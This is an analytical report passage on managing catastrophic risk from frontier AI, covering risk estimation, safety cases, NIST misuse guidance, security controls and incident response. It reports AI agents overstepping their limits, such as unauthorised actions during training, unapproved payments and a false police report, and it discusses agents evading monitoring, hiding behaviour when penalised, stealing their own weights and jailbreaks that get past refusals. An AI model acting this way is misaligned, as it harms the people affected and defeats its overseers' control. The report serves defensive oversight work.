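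Ransomware is also an easy case because it happens often enough to leave records. Murray and colleagues could check whether the ransom income in their model was plausible against a published worldwide total of $813 million for 2024. No such total exists for AI-assisted pandemics. If nobody currently attempts a particular attack, the starting number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any increase still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and say that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different approach.

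They also acknowledge that their method handles extreme losses poorly, because it asks experts about average harm and a few enormous losses may account for much of that average. They suggest modelling extreme losses separately and telling decision-makers how likely harm is to exceed a given amount. This would clearly distinguish the two invented risks, since Risk A has practically no chance of costing more than $1 billion in a year and Risk B has a one-in-10,000 chance.

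Murray and colleagues describe similar estimates for biology by Righetti and Halstead. These start from a hypothetical trial result, such as AI increasing by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and estimate how much likelier an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become. A trial reported by Hong and colleagues, including Righetti, shows how hard it is to measure such an effect. The observed difference was minus 1.4 percentage points, based on nine successes in total.

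### Asking experts

Where there are no records, someone has to estimate the missing numbers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites a precedent from nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants.

For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues used a structured procedure to collect estimates from nine cybersecurity experts. The researchers described a test task and asked what each input would be if attackers had an AI that could do it. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons, and each gave a second set of estimates independently. Murray and colleagues kept the differences between experts in the final distribution,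 so that strong disagreement would widen the range.

The procedure can reveal misunderstandings, but it did not remove all of them. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting value without AI, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every task, however difficult. Only nine of the 43 experts approached took part, so the group may have been unrepresentative.

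Discussion cannot correct an error that everyone shares. Before the biology trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. One trial does not discredit expert judgement, and the forecasters erred on the side of caution. But their prediction for the AI group was about five times too high, for an outcome that researchers could observe within eight weeks. Errors about an unprecedented attack could easily be larger, and nobody would discover them in time to correct them.

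### Safety cases

A scenario model follows events from cause to harm. A safety case starts from a conclusion, such as "releasing this model does not create an unacceptable risk of a biological attack", and sets out the claims that would have to be true for that conclusion to hold. One claim might be that the filters stop nearly all dangerous requests, and another that nobody can steal the model and run it without filters. A scenario model can provide some of the evidence for these claims, for instance by showing which routes to harm the developer has considered.

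This structure lets critics challenge specific claims. It also shows how hard it is to be confident in the conclusion. If an argument needs ten independent claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, it can be only about 90% sure of all ten. To be 99.9% sure of the whole argument, it would need to be 99.99% sure of each claim. Murray and colleagues warn that simple ways of combining such figures assume the claims are independent, which they may not be. A single mistake about how attackers behave could undermine several claims at once.

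A flaw in the argument can raise the risk of catastrophe without making catastrophe certain. Suppose the yearly risk is one in a million if the argument is sound and one in 1,000 if it has a serious flaw. With a 10% chance of such a flaw, the overall risk is about one in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Evidence that the risk is one in ten million if the argument is sound would therefore make almost no difference to the overall estimate, while paying outsiders to look for flaws could change it substantially.

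### False precision

Murray and colleagues' results table gives the upper estimate for ransomware to a hundredth of a cent, as $1,748,881,431.3670, but the range around it shows that even the first digit is doubtful. A reader can easily quote such a figure without its range. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

The usual reply is that decisions imply a number anyway. If a safeguard would remove Risk B completely for $50 million a year, a company that goes by expected losses to everyone and decides not to buy it is acting as if the yearly chance of disaster were below one in 20,000. Murray and colleagues also argue that forecasters can improve by making predictions such as "damage will rise tenfold", which can turn out to be wrong, whereas "damage will rise significantly" hardly can. This helps with ransomware but does little for Risk B, because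 there may be no damage to observe for thousands of years.

The reply shows that refusing to estimate does not avoid the question, but it does not make anyone's estimate reliable. Much of the time, though, a company does not need a reliable estimate. It can check whether its decision would change anywhere within the plausible range:

| Yearly cost of removing Risk B | If the expected loss is $1 million | If it is $100 million | If it is $10 billion |
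| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500,000 | Worth buying | Worth buying | Worth buying |
| $50 million | Not worth buying | Worth buying | Worth buying |
| $20 billion | Not worth buying | Not worth buying | Not worth buying |

Only the decision to buy the $50 million safeguard depends on which estimate is right. If the company finds all three equally plausible, the average expected loss is $3.4 billion, and it should buy the safeguard without waiting for a better estimate.

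## From outcomes to specific controls

Once a developer decides to guard against a danger, it has to choose safeguards. For computer security, it can look them up in NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53. Ee and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that frontier AI had no comparable catalogue. NIST has since started three documents that could fill part of the gap: guidelines on the misuse of powerful models (AI 800-1), a version of the CSF for AI (the Cyber AI Profile), and selections of SP 800-53 controls for AI systems (the control overlays). None of the three was final by October 2026.

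### Seven objectives against misuse

AI 800-1 is voluntary guidance, mainly for the companies that first develop "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could do serious harm, for example by helping non-experts make weapons. NIST issued the first draft in July 2024 and revised it after NIST received comments from more than 70 experts. In the second draft of AI 800-1, dated January 2025, NIST sets seven objectives and suggests 20 practices for achieving them. A count of the entries gives 94 recommendations on how to carry out the practices:

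| Objective | Practices | Recommendations | An example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Identify potential misuse | 3 | 19 | Before training, list who might misuse the model and how |
| 2. Plan to manage the risk | 2 | 10 | Match each expected capability to the safeguards it would need |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access | 2 | 9 | Limit which employees can reach the weights |
| 4. Measure the risk | 2 | 17 | Have a skilled team try to get around the safeguards |
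| 5. Reduce the risk before deployment | 3 | 9 | Limit or delay a release if the safeguards are inadequate |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | 5 | 18 | Reward outsiders who report flaws |
| 7. Disclose how the company manages the risk | 3 | 12 | Publish regular transparency reports |
| Total | 20 | 94 | |

This would help the developer in the earlier example, which adopted all 72 outcomes of the AI RMF without asking its model any questions about pathogens. Under Objective 1, it would study models already in use with similar abilities to forecast what its own model might do. It would then write "threat profiles" before training. Each profile names a possible attacker, the steps the attacker would have to complete, which of those steps the model could help with, and the harm that would follow.

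An appendix on chemical and biological misuse gives the developer a starting point by describing three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group with some money, a trained scientist acting alone, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It also outlines scenarios, such as the release of an agent that could start a pandemic. NIST acknowledges that companies may lack the expertise to assess such threats, and suggests that government agencies share what they know about attackers. Another appendix applies the guidelines to cyber misuse.

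The advice on testing is more specific than anything in the AI RMF. Developers can start with cheap automated tests and move to more expensive, realistic ones if the results are worrying or unclear. They should try to get the model to perform as well as possible, and allow for attackers who have more time or money than the testers. If the real task is too dangerous to attempt, they can substitute a safe one that needs the same skills, such as making a harmless biological agent with similar properties.

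NIST also lists the records that would show whether a developer had carried out each practice. For a test of the safeguards, these include the testers' expertise and the time and model access they had. An assessor with these records could distinguish a serious test from a token one.

### What AI 800-1 leaves out

AI 800-1 covers only deliberate misuse, and in a footnote NIST excludes accidental harm to public safety. Yet the definition of a dual-use model includes evading human control through deception among the abilities that can qualify a model. A model could therefore come under the guidelines because it might escape control, but its developer would find advice only about people who might misuse it. The guidelines also leave out correlated failure, since it doesn't involve anyone misusing a model.

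The guidelines do not cover smaller, specialised models, although NIST acknowledges that many of these can also be misused. For example, a model that designs proteins might be more useful to a skilled attacker than a chatbot would be.

NIST still leaves the acceptable amount of risk to the developer, whose records should explain why a deployment was within the organisation's own tolerance. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put risk thresholds first among the five changes it wanted in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). NIST suggests a margin of safety that is larger for more severe or less certain risks. But it also tells developers to measure a model's risk against the tools attackers already have, including existing models. That baseline rises with every release, which is the problem Ziosi and colleagues warned about.

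NIST does not seem to have finalised AI 800-1. Its project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, still described it as a draft. The change of government may be part of the reason, since the draft relies partly on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked within days of the draft's release. NIST still plans to draw on the text for the overlays.

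### Protecting organisations that use AI

The other two projects start from cybersecurity. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft from December 2025, go through the CSF's outcomes from three angles:

- Secure: protecting an organisation's AI systems, along with the data and suppliers they depend on;
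- Defend: using AI for cyber defence, for instance to detect attacks sooner;
- Thwart: withstanding attacks that use AI, such as phone calls with a faked voice or malicious software that adapts.

NIST proposes a priority of 1, 2 or 3 for each subcategory in its *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), the slides from a public meeting that January. These priorities address a weakness of the CSF, whose Core does not rank its outcomes. Security chiefs had told NIST that they were already fully occupied with current operations and would benefit from help setting priorities.

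NIST planned to issue a fuller public draft during 2026. In a paper for a working session on 28 April, NIST (2026) was still proposing changes for the next draft. On the project page, renamed NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* after the September executive order, NIST says it "is developing" the profile.

An overlay is a selection of controls for a particular technology or situation. Its writers start from a standard set, add or remove controls, and can fill in blanks such as how often to repeat a check. NIST plans overlays for five uses of AI: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. It originally hoped to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued only an outline of the predictive AI overlay, with a few worked examples. The project page listed nothing newer in October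 2026.

Both projects mainly protect organisations that use AI. For the Secure area, Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of power grids that use AI to balance loads. The overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. If a customer persuades a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen, all three goals are still met, because no secret data has leaked, nobody has tampered with the system, and it is still running.

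The Thwart area is a partial exception. If criminals use a frontier model to launch cyberattacks on hospitals, a hospital that has prepared for such attacks will suffer less, whatever the developer does. Such preparation could prevent a great deal of harm from cyber misuse, but it does nothing about a pandemic. A small hospital may also be unable to keep up with attackers whose tools improve every few months.

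NIST (2025) has suggested mapping its older controls, SP 800-53, to its newer guidance on misuse, AI 800-1. The mapping would let developers build on security work they already do. NIST described it as "resources pending".

### Following the theft of a model

Existing controls help most against the theft of model weights, because the weights are files and companies have decades of experience protecting files. At the January workshop, NIST said that controls for AI systems "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software".

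Suppose a developer fears that a foreign state will steal its newest model. The table follows the problem from an outcome in the CSF down to specific controls:

| Level | What the developer should do | What it still has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CSF outcome PR.AA-05 | Set, enforce and review access permissions | Which safeguards to use |
| AI 800-1, Practice 3.2 | Limit access to the weights, require two people to act together, or both; guard against large transfers of data | How many people may have access, and how large a transfer to allow |
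| SP 800-53 controls AC-6, AC-3(2) and SC-7(10) | Give nobody more access than they need; require two people to approve chosen actions; prevent and test for unauthorised transfers | Which actions need two people, and how often to test |
| Planned overlay for AI developers | Apply a tailored set of controls, possibly with some blanks filled in | Unknown until NIST issues it |

A control's settings matter as much as the choice of control. A thief who can send data out at ten gigabits per second can copy two terabytes of model weights in about 27 minutes. At one megabit per second, the same theft takes about six months, which gives the developer far more time to notice. A developer with either limit could say that it guards against large transfers. A strict limit works the same way whether the sender is a hacker, a dishonest employee or the model itself, so it would also help against some forms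 of loss of control.

NIST proposes to start the overlays from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53, which includes AC-6 but neither AC-3(2) nor SC-7(10). An overlay could add both, and NIST asked participants at the workshop whether the moderate baseline was adequate for AI. It probably is not adequate for weights that a state would try hard to steal. SP 800-172, which assumes a skilled and persistent attacker, would be a better place to start.

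AI 800-1 also makes a recommendation that is stronger than any of these controls. If a model would be safe only as long as it stays secret, NIST advises developers not to build it until they have "sufficiently mitigated" the risk of theft. If that risk later rises, they should adjust or halt development until it is under control. NIST does not specify how much mitigation is sufficient.

The research organisation RAND has proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers that the defences should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. A developer could promise to reach level 4 before it trains a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. This would give outsiders a specific claim to test, which a promise of "appropriate" security does not, although it would still be difficult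 to judge whether the defences would stop attackers at that level.

None of this helps if a developer publishes the weights. NIST warns that a developer can do very little to withdraw weights once they are widely available, and suggests first offering the model through the developer's own servers to see how people use it.

### Getting developers to apply the controls

Companies need a reason to adopt controls, however good the controls are. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that an effective system needs four things: a capable body in charge, security requirements, a way to verify that companies meet them, and penalties for companies that don't. NIST's documents could supply the requirements,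 but the other three would have to come from elsewhere.

The report compares four arrangements for frontier developers:

| Arrangement | Security achieved | Likelihood that companies comply | Burden on industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government standards that bind every high-risk developer | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
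| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation, with some help from government | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on the case studies, interviews and earlier literature, and do not measure how secure each arrangement would make a developer. The pattern is still plausible, because a voluntary scheme has to be lenient enough for companies to join, and defences against a state are expensive. Only the first arrangement in the table explicitly aims to stop state attackers.

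Mitch and colleagues think strict government standards may be justified if frontier AI could eventually cause a catastrophe, and lighter ones if the danger is smaller. The current US approach, including the voluntary White House accord, is closest to the last row.

### How detailed should the controls be?

The financial sector's 2026 adaptation of the AI RMF has 230 controls, about three for every outcome in the original, which is some evidence that an industry can write detailed controls for AI. Banks have an advantage because they have dealt with many of their hazards for decades, including wrongly refused loans, fraud and leaks of customer data. If a bank starts comparing loan refusal rates each month, it can see within a year whether the comparison catches unfair decisions, and drop it if it does not.

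Frontier developers rarely get such feedback on catastrophic misuse. NIST concedes in AI 800-1 that safeguards are often "brittle" and that few techniques exist for judging whether they would hold up in real conditions. For example, a model trained to refuse a harmful request may comply when an attacker rewords it. If NIST published 1,000 controls against misuse, nobody could show that most of them worked. The catalogue is missing partly because NIST has been slow and partly because the science needed to test these controls is lacking.

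Detailed rules also go out of date. AI 800-1 applies to models with at least "tens of billions of parameters". If developers learn to build smaller models that are equally dangerous, those models will fall outside the definition until someone changes it. The CSF outcome on access permissions avoids this problem because it has no such threshold.

Companies can also follow a detailed rule without getting the benefit. Suppose a control requires developers to have experts attack a model's safeguards before release, and that these experts would find a particular weakness about once in every 50 hours of work. A developer that tests for ten hours has an 18% chance of finding it, and one that tests for 200 hours has a 98% chance, but both could comply with the control. Adding a 200-hour minimum would help until companies started meeting it with cheaper, less skilled testers.

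But an outcome with no specified controls is even easier to claim. A developer could claim to meet "The developer manages the risk of misuse" after a ten-hour test, a 200-hour test or no test at all, and an assessor would have no grounds for objecting.

The best level of detail depends on how well people understand the safeguard. Two-person approval, limits on outgoing data and penetration testing have long records in cybersecurity, so a standard could require them now and set minimum values. For filters and refusals, a standard would do better to specify the evidence it requires and leave the method open. The developer would have to report who attacked the safeguards, for how long, with what access and how often they succeeded. It could then replace a weak filter with a better one without waiting for NIST to revise a document, and an assessor could still see whether the new one worked. The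 government-enforced standards that Mitch and colleagues envisage would similarly combine fixed requirements with stated outcomes and adjust both to the level of risk.

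## Detecting, responding to and recovering from incidents

Even good controls sometimes fail. An organisation then has to notice the failure, limit the damage and get back to normal. The CSF has separate outcomes for most of these steps, while the AI RMF covers them with a few broad ones, mostly under Manage. Suppose a company's AI agent starts sending customers' files to strangers. The nearest outcomes are:

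| What the staff need to do | CSF | AI RMF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide whether the event is an incident | DE.AE-08 | No separate outcome |
| Rank it against other incidents | RS.MA-03 | No separate outcome |
| Stop the damage from spreading | RS.MI-01 | Manage 2.4, on switching systems off |
| Find the cause | RS.AN-03 | No separate outcome |
| Preserve the evidence | RS.AN-07 | No separate outcome |
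| Check restored systems before relying on them | RC.RP-05 | No separate outcome |
| Tell the people affected | RS.CO-02 | Manage 4.3 |

Manage 4.3 also covers following a documented process for incidents, so a company could fit every row under it. But a process that never looks for an incident's cause would also satisfy it. Manage 4.3 applies to errors as well as incidents, so it covers a chatbot that recommends a lethal dose of a drug even when nobody has attacked it.

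### Incident response organised by the CSF

NIST gives fuller advice in SP 800-61, its guide to cybersecurity incidents. Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced a 2012 version and is organized around the CSF's six functions.

The 2012 version described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment and recovery; and a final review. Nelson and colleagues explain that this suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and usually over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so lessons held until the final review may come too late for the next attack.

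In revision 3, the Govern, Identify and Protect functions cover preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response. Staff feed lessons into the Improvement category of Identify as soon as they learn them, which connects the response to preparation.

The guide is a community profile of the CSF that gives each outcome a high, medium or low priority for incident response and adds recommendations to some of them. For example, setting a risk tolerance (GV.RM-02) has a low priority because it supports incident response only indirectly. That rating is less suitable for a frontier developer than for most organisations, because the developer's staff may have minutes to decide whether an agent's behaviour justifies stopping an expensive training run. They can decide much faster if the company has already settled how much risk it accepts. Nelson and colleagues encourage organisations to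 change the priorities, so a developer could raise this one.

The guidance leaves out detailed procedures because they change too often for a single document, but it recommends a policy on who may disconnect or shut down equipment. Without such a policy, an engineer who notices a problem overnight may wait for an executive's approval before acting.

They also point out that a service provider may notice an attack before its customers do, because it can compare events across all of them. A model developer is in a similar position. A hospital whose AI system fails sees one odd fault, but a developer that serves 1,000 hospitals could see the same fault at all of them. Incident monitoring by developers could therefore help with correlated failures.

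### When the AI system is the source of harm

SP 800-61 uses the definition of an incident in federal law, which covers events that threaten, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, and events that violate a law or policy on security or acceptable use. All seven of its examples involve an attacker. CISA ran an exercise on AI incidents with more than 50 experts, and those incidents were also threats to an AI system, connected systems or their data, according to SecurityWeek.

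An agent can do harm using access that its operator gave it. Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers, and the agent pays a firm that nobody approved. No secret has leaked, nobody has broken in, and every system is still running. The company could call the payment a policy violation, so the legal definition of an incident may still apply. But staff trained to look for an intruder would find only the agent's valid account, and locking outsiders out would not stop further payments.

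Japan's AI safety institute similarly finds that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately address AI decisions whose reasons nobody can observe, or abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. Staff who cannot tell how far a problem extends may shut down much more than they need to, which in a hospital could injure patients.

Such incidents became common in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The executive's own count is over 80, which suggests that the total depends heavily on what counts as a case. A security company has a commercial interest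 in a high number, but even 30 cases in four months require a procedure for handling them.

### The practices of October 2026

The developers' 2023 commitments had omitted incident response. On 16 October 2026, the federal agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for it in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA was thinking particularly of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the government's most detailed cybersecurity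 guidance on the environments in which developers test models.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" (SI is the federal term for AI) as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit limits the operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. Actions are "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take them. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

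The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, for instance when an agent breaks into another company's network. Here is how the definitions would apply to some invented cases:

| Event | Control incident? |
| --- | --- |
| An agent makes a large payment that its operator had ruled out | Yes |
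| The same agent tries to pay, but the bank's server happens to be down | Near-miss |
| An attacker tricks the agent into paying | No, because the attacker directed it |
| A customer persuades a chatbot to help with a pathogen | No, for the same reason |
| A flaw in a shared model makes ten hospitals' systems fail on the same day | No, unless an agent also oversteps its limits |

The practices therefore deal mainly with loss of control, which NIST left out of its 2024 Generative AI Profile. They are much less useful against misuse and correlated failure.

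The TechRadar contributor objects that the definition excludes agents tricked by attackers. The agencies' exclusion is defensible, since existing cybersecurity procedures already deal with attackers. But when an incident begins, staff may not know whether anybody tricked the agent, and the damage looks the same either way. Staff would do better to follow both sets of procedures until they find out.

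The agencies group the practices into five phases. The table draws on their text and, for the later phases, on a summary in the National Law Review:

| Phase | Practices | What the organisation should achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Agents can reach only what their task requires, staff can stop them quickly, and everyone has rehearsed the response |
| Detect | 3 and 4 | Staff notice unexpected activity, and agents cannot interfere with the monitoring |
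| Respond | 5 and 6 | Staff preserve the evidence, stop the activity and check whether similar agents did the same |
| Recover | 7 | Staff confirm that containment works before agents resume, and record the risk that remains |
| Report | 8 to 10 | Affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public learn what happened |

Many of the recommendations carry the code of a CSF outcome, so a company that already uses the CSF can see which existing work to extend. Limiting what agents can reach comes under PR.AA-05, the outcome on access permissions. Clear criteria for severity come under RS.MA-03, and drills come under ID.IM-02, which belongs to the Improvement category. The means to stop an agent come under RS.MI-01, "Incidents are contained". This is a Respond outcome, but the agencies put it in the Prepare phase because a company must build the means to stop an agent before an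 incident occurs. The recommendation to tell agents the limits of their task has no CSF code, probably because ordinary software does not interpret its instructions.

The practices also include precautions that a conventional incident plan would lack. The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. If an incident happens during training, the recovery should not reinforce the behaviour involved or make it harder to detect. Simply penalising the behaviour might teach the model to hide it.

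The agencies set no limit on risk. A developer starts or resumes a run only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. The agencies still list common severity scores as future work. Until those scores exist, each developer decides how serious an incident has to be before the stricter practices apply.

### Plans for SP 800-61 and gaps in monitoring

To improve preparation for incidents, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended building AI into existing incident-response doctrine (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026). More than 400 people attended the workshop, and NIST published the findings on 2 November as Internal Report (IR) 8621. NIST's notice *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of SP 800-61 among the main areas for future work.

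NIST is considering two parts, according to MeriTalk. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Part B matters more for catastrophic risk, because it could include both a customer's misuse of a model and a flaw that many hospitals share. Part B is also less certain, and NIST has set no deadline for either part.

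NIST may also revise its advice on keeping logs. Workshop participants wanted investigators to have records of what users asked an AI system and what it did, but those records can contain sensitive information. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains that logs matter more for AI than for most software because an AI system may behave differently when investigators try to repeat an incident. Participants also doubted that conventional monitoring would detect a change in a model's behaviour, or that isolating one computer would stop an agent with access to many services.

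NIST addressed the monitoring of released systems separately in AI 800-4, a March 2026 report. It covers six categories of monitoring, and the biggest blind spot is human factors, according to an unsigned reference page, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*. Human factors broadly means how people use a system and react to it. For example, an employee who has approved an agent's last 500 requests may approve the next one without reading it. A log of the agent's actions would show the approval, but not that the employee had stopped paying attention. A developer that relies on human approval as a safeguard against loss of control would have to monitor the approvers as well as the agent.

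### How much a response can do about catastrophe

Response helps most when harm accumulates slowly. If a fault costs $1 million a day, finding it after two days instead of 72 saves $70 million. Speed matters even more if the harm grows. If the damage doubles every day, stopping it on day 7 instead of day 10 prevents seven-eighths of it. But if all the damage happens in the first minute, responding days earlier prevents none of it.

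Developers have been slow to discover some of the 2026 incidents. TechRadar's contributor reports that Anthropic said one model's false report to the police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach. Neither delay led to a catastrophe, but a dangerous agent could do a lot of harm in ten weeks.

Workshop participants warned that agent failures and automated attacks may also happen faster than people can respond. In December, CISA called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). The October practices include automatic responses, which remove the delay while somebody decides what to do. An automatic response still depends on a monitor detecting the problem, so it is least reliable against behaviour that nobody expected.

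Developers lose the ability to contain some harms almost immediately. Nobody can recall stolen weights once a thief has copied them. An attacker who gets instructions for a biological attack from a model may need no more help from it, but may still need weeks to grow the pathogen. If the developer notices the conversation in that time, the police may be able to prevent the attack. Once the pathogen is released, doctors and public health authorities handle the response, and the developer can do little except keep the model from helping anyone else.

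A company's incident plan is also too narrow for a failure that affects a whole country, because a developer can switch off its own model but has no authority to decide matters such as which hospitals get electricity first. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that failures of advanced AI could disrupt essential services and infrastructure, and argue for comprehensive emergency protocols.

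Sharing reports of near-misses is probably the practices' strongest contribution to preventing a catastrophe. Suppose a developer has three independent safeguards, each of which stops nine in ten dangerous actions. Of 1,000 such actions, the first two safeguards stop 990, the third stops nine, and one causes a disaster. If the developer has a disaster once every 20 years on average, it will see a near-miss that only the third safeguard stops about once every two years. Four such developers that pool their reports will see almost two a year. They can then repair the first two safeguards long before any of them has a disaster.

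The agencies ask developers to share near-misses voluntarily with NIST's AI centre and the NSA. If only the government sees a report, it does little to help other developers with the same weakness prevent an incident. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), another set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes a formal report to the authorities from a continuing exchange of knowledge among developers, researchers and governments.

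Common definitions make such an exchange easier. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can spot patterns across developers without shared definitions, compatible records and agreements to share data. The October document provides the definitions. The post also describes harms, such as state-run influence campaigns, that produced no signal in any developer's systems, so even complete reporting would miss them.

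Developers also have reasons not to report near-misses. A company with excellent monitoring will find more of them than a careless one, and will look worse if it reports them all, especially if regulators and journalists treat a high count as proof of poor safety. Near-misses also give little warning of a flaw that defeats all three safeguards at once, because the first event to reveal such a flaw may be the disaster itself.

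## What certification, audit and law add

A company that says it follows the AI RMF has usually assessed itself. NIST does not inspect companies or issue certificates for the framework, so the claim alone proves very little. A regulator could treat a false claim as deceptive advertising, but only after finding out what the company did. Certification, independent audits and laws let someone outside the company check.

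### Guidance and requirements from ISO

Three ISO standards cover similar ground to the AI RMF. ISO publishes two of them jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

ISO 31000 describes the general risk-management process, from setting criteria to treating risks. ISO/IEC 23894 applies that process to AI and offers guidance that any organisation can adapt, according to the catalogue entry for its European edition (CEN-CENELEC, *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024*, 2024). Both documents give advice, not requirements, so a company cannot be certified as meeting them. Ziosi and colleagues base their review on both and find that such methods are still used comparatively little for frontier AI.

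ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that the standard has the same structure as ISO's standards for quality and information security. A company already certified to one of those standards can therefore reuse some of its procedures.

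NIST has published a table that matches AI RMF outcomes to a final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Some matches are loose. For example, for Govern 1.7, which covers retiring AI systems safely, NIST lists only the standard's guidance on operating and monitoring a system.

Private certification bodies, rather than ISO itself, carry out the audits and award certificates. ISO/IEC (2025) set requirements for these bodies in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006. A certificate is typically valid for three years, with a smaller audit each year. It shows that an organisation has a documented and audited process for identifying and treating AI risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this does not establish that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

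### How a dangerous model could pass

Suppose the developer whose model can coach a novice through making a pathogen applies for a certificate. The developer first decides what the certificate will cover. If it includes its chatbot but leaves out the team that trains new models, the auditor has no reason to ask how that team tests for dangerous abilities.

ISO/IEC 42001 then requires the developer to set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that the content of these criteria has to come from context, contracts or law. Executives who tolerate a 1% chance of enabling a mass-casualty attack could write that figure into their criteria, and the auditor would check whether staff applied it consistently.

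Next, the developer chooses controls. An annex to the standard lists 38, grouped under nine objectives that cover subjects such as impact assessment, data and suppliers. The developer compares these with its own safeguards, then writes a "statement of applicability" explaining which controls it uses and why it leaves out the others. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page for customers, acknowledges that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

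The auditor collects evidence by reading documents, interviewing staff and sampling records. If the developer has assessed 200 AI systems and only one could help with a pathogen, an auditor who picks ten assessments at random has a 5% chance of picking that system's assessment. On a certificate for Google's energy management, issued under a different ISO standard, EY CertifyPoint (2023) cites the "inherent limitations" of sampling and disclaims any assurance about the organisation's performance.

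The developer could pass with a risk list containing only biased answers, leaked data and security flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* gives security vulnerabilities and algorithmic bias as examples of risks to address, so a company that followed those examples closely would leave out catastrophic risks.

An auditor has the best chance of raising the subject during the impact assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess what their AI systems could do to individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. This is stronger than the Core of the AI RMF, which has no subcategory on misuse. The auditor could start with the most capable model instead of a random sample, and ask:

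- why the assessment does not mention biological weapons, when other developers' safety policies do;
- who with knowledge of pathogens contributed to it;
- how the company's criteria treat a small chance of thousands of deaths.

If the developer had no good answers, the auditor could record a "nonconformity", a failure to meet a requirement, which the developer would have to correct. But the certification body Schellman says the standard is less prescriptive about how to do an impact assessment, so the developer could defend a cursory one.

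The auditor also could not tell the developer what limit to adopt. Under ISO/IEC 42006, certification bodies must not recommend specific solutions for a client's AI systems or management, according to the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies. The rule sensibly keeps auditors from auditing their own advice, but it means that knowledge of how to manage a catastrophic risk has to come from someone other than the auditor.

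*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) identifies another gap in the standard, which does not cover whether staff understand the systems they work on. An engineer might sign off an AI-written safety test without knowing what it measures, and the audit trail would not show this.

### Which developers hold a certificate

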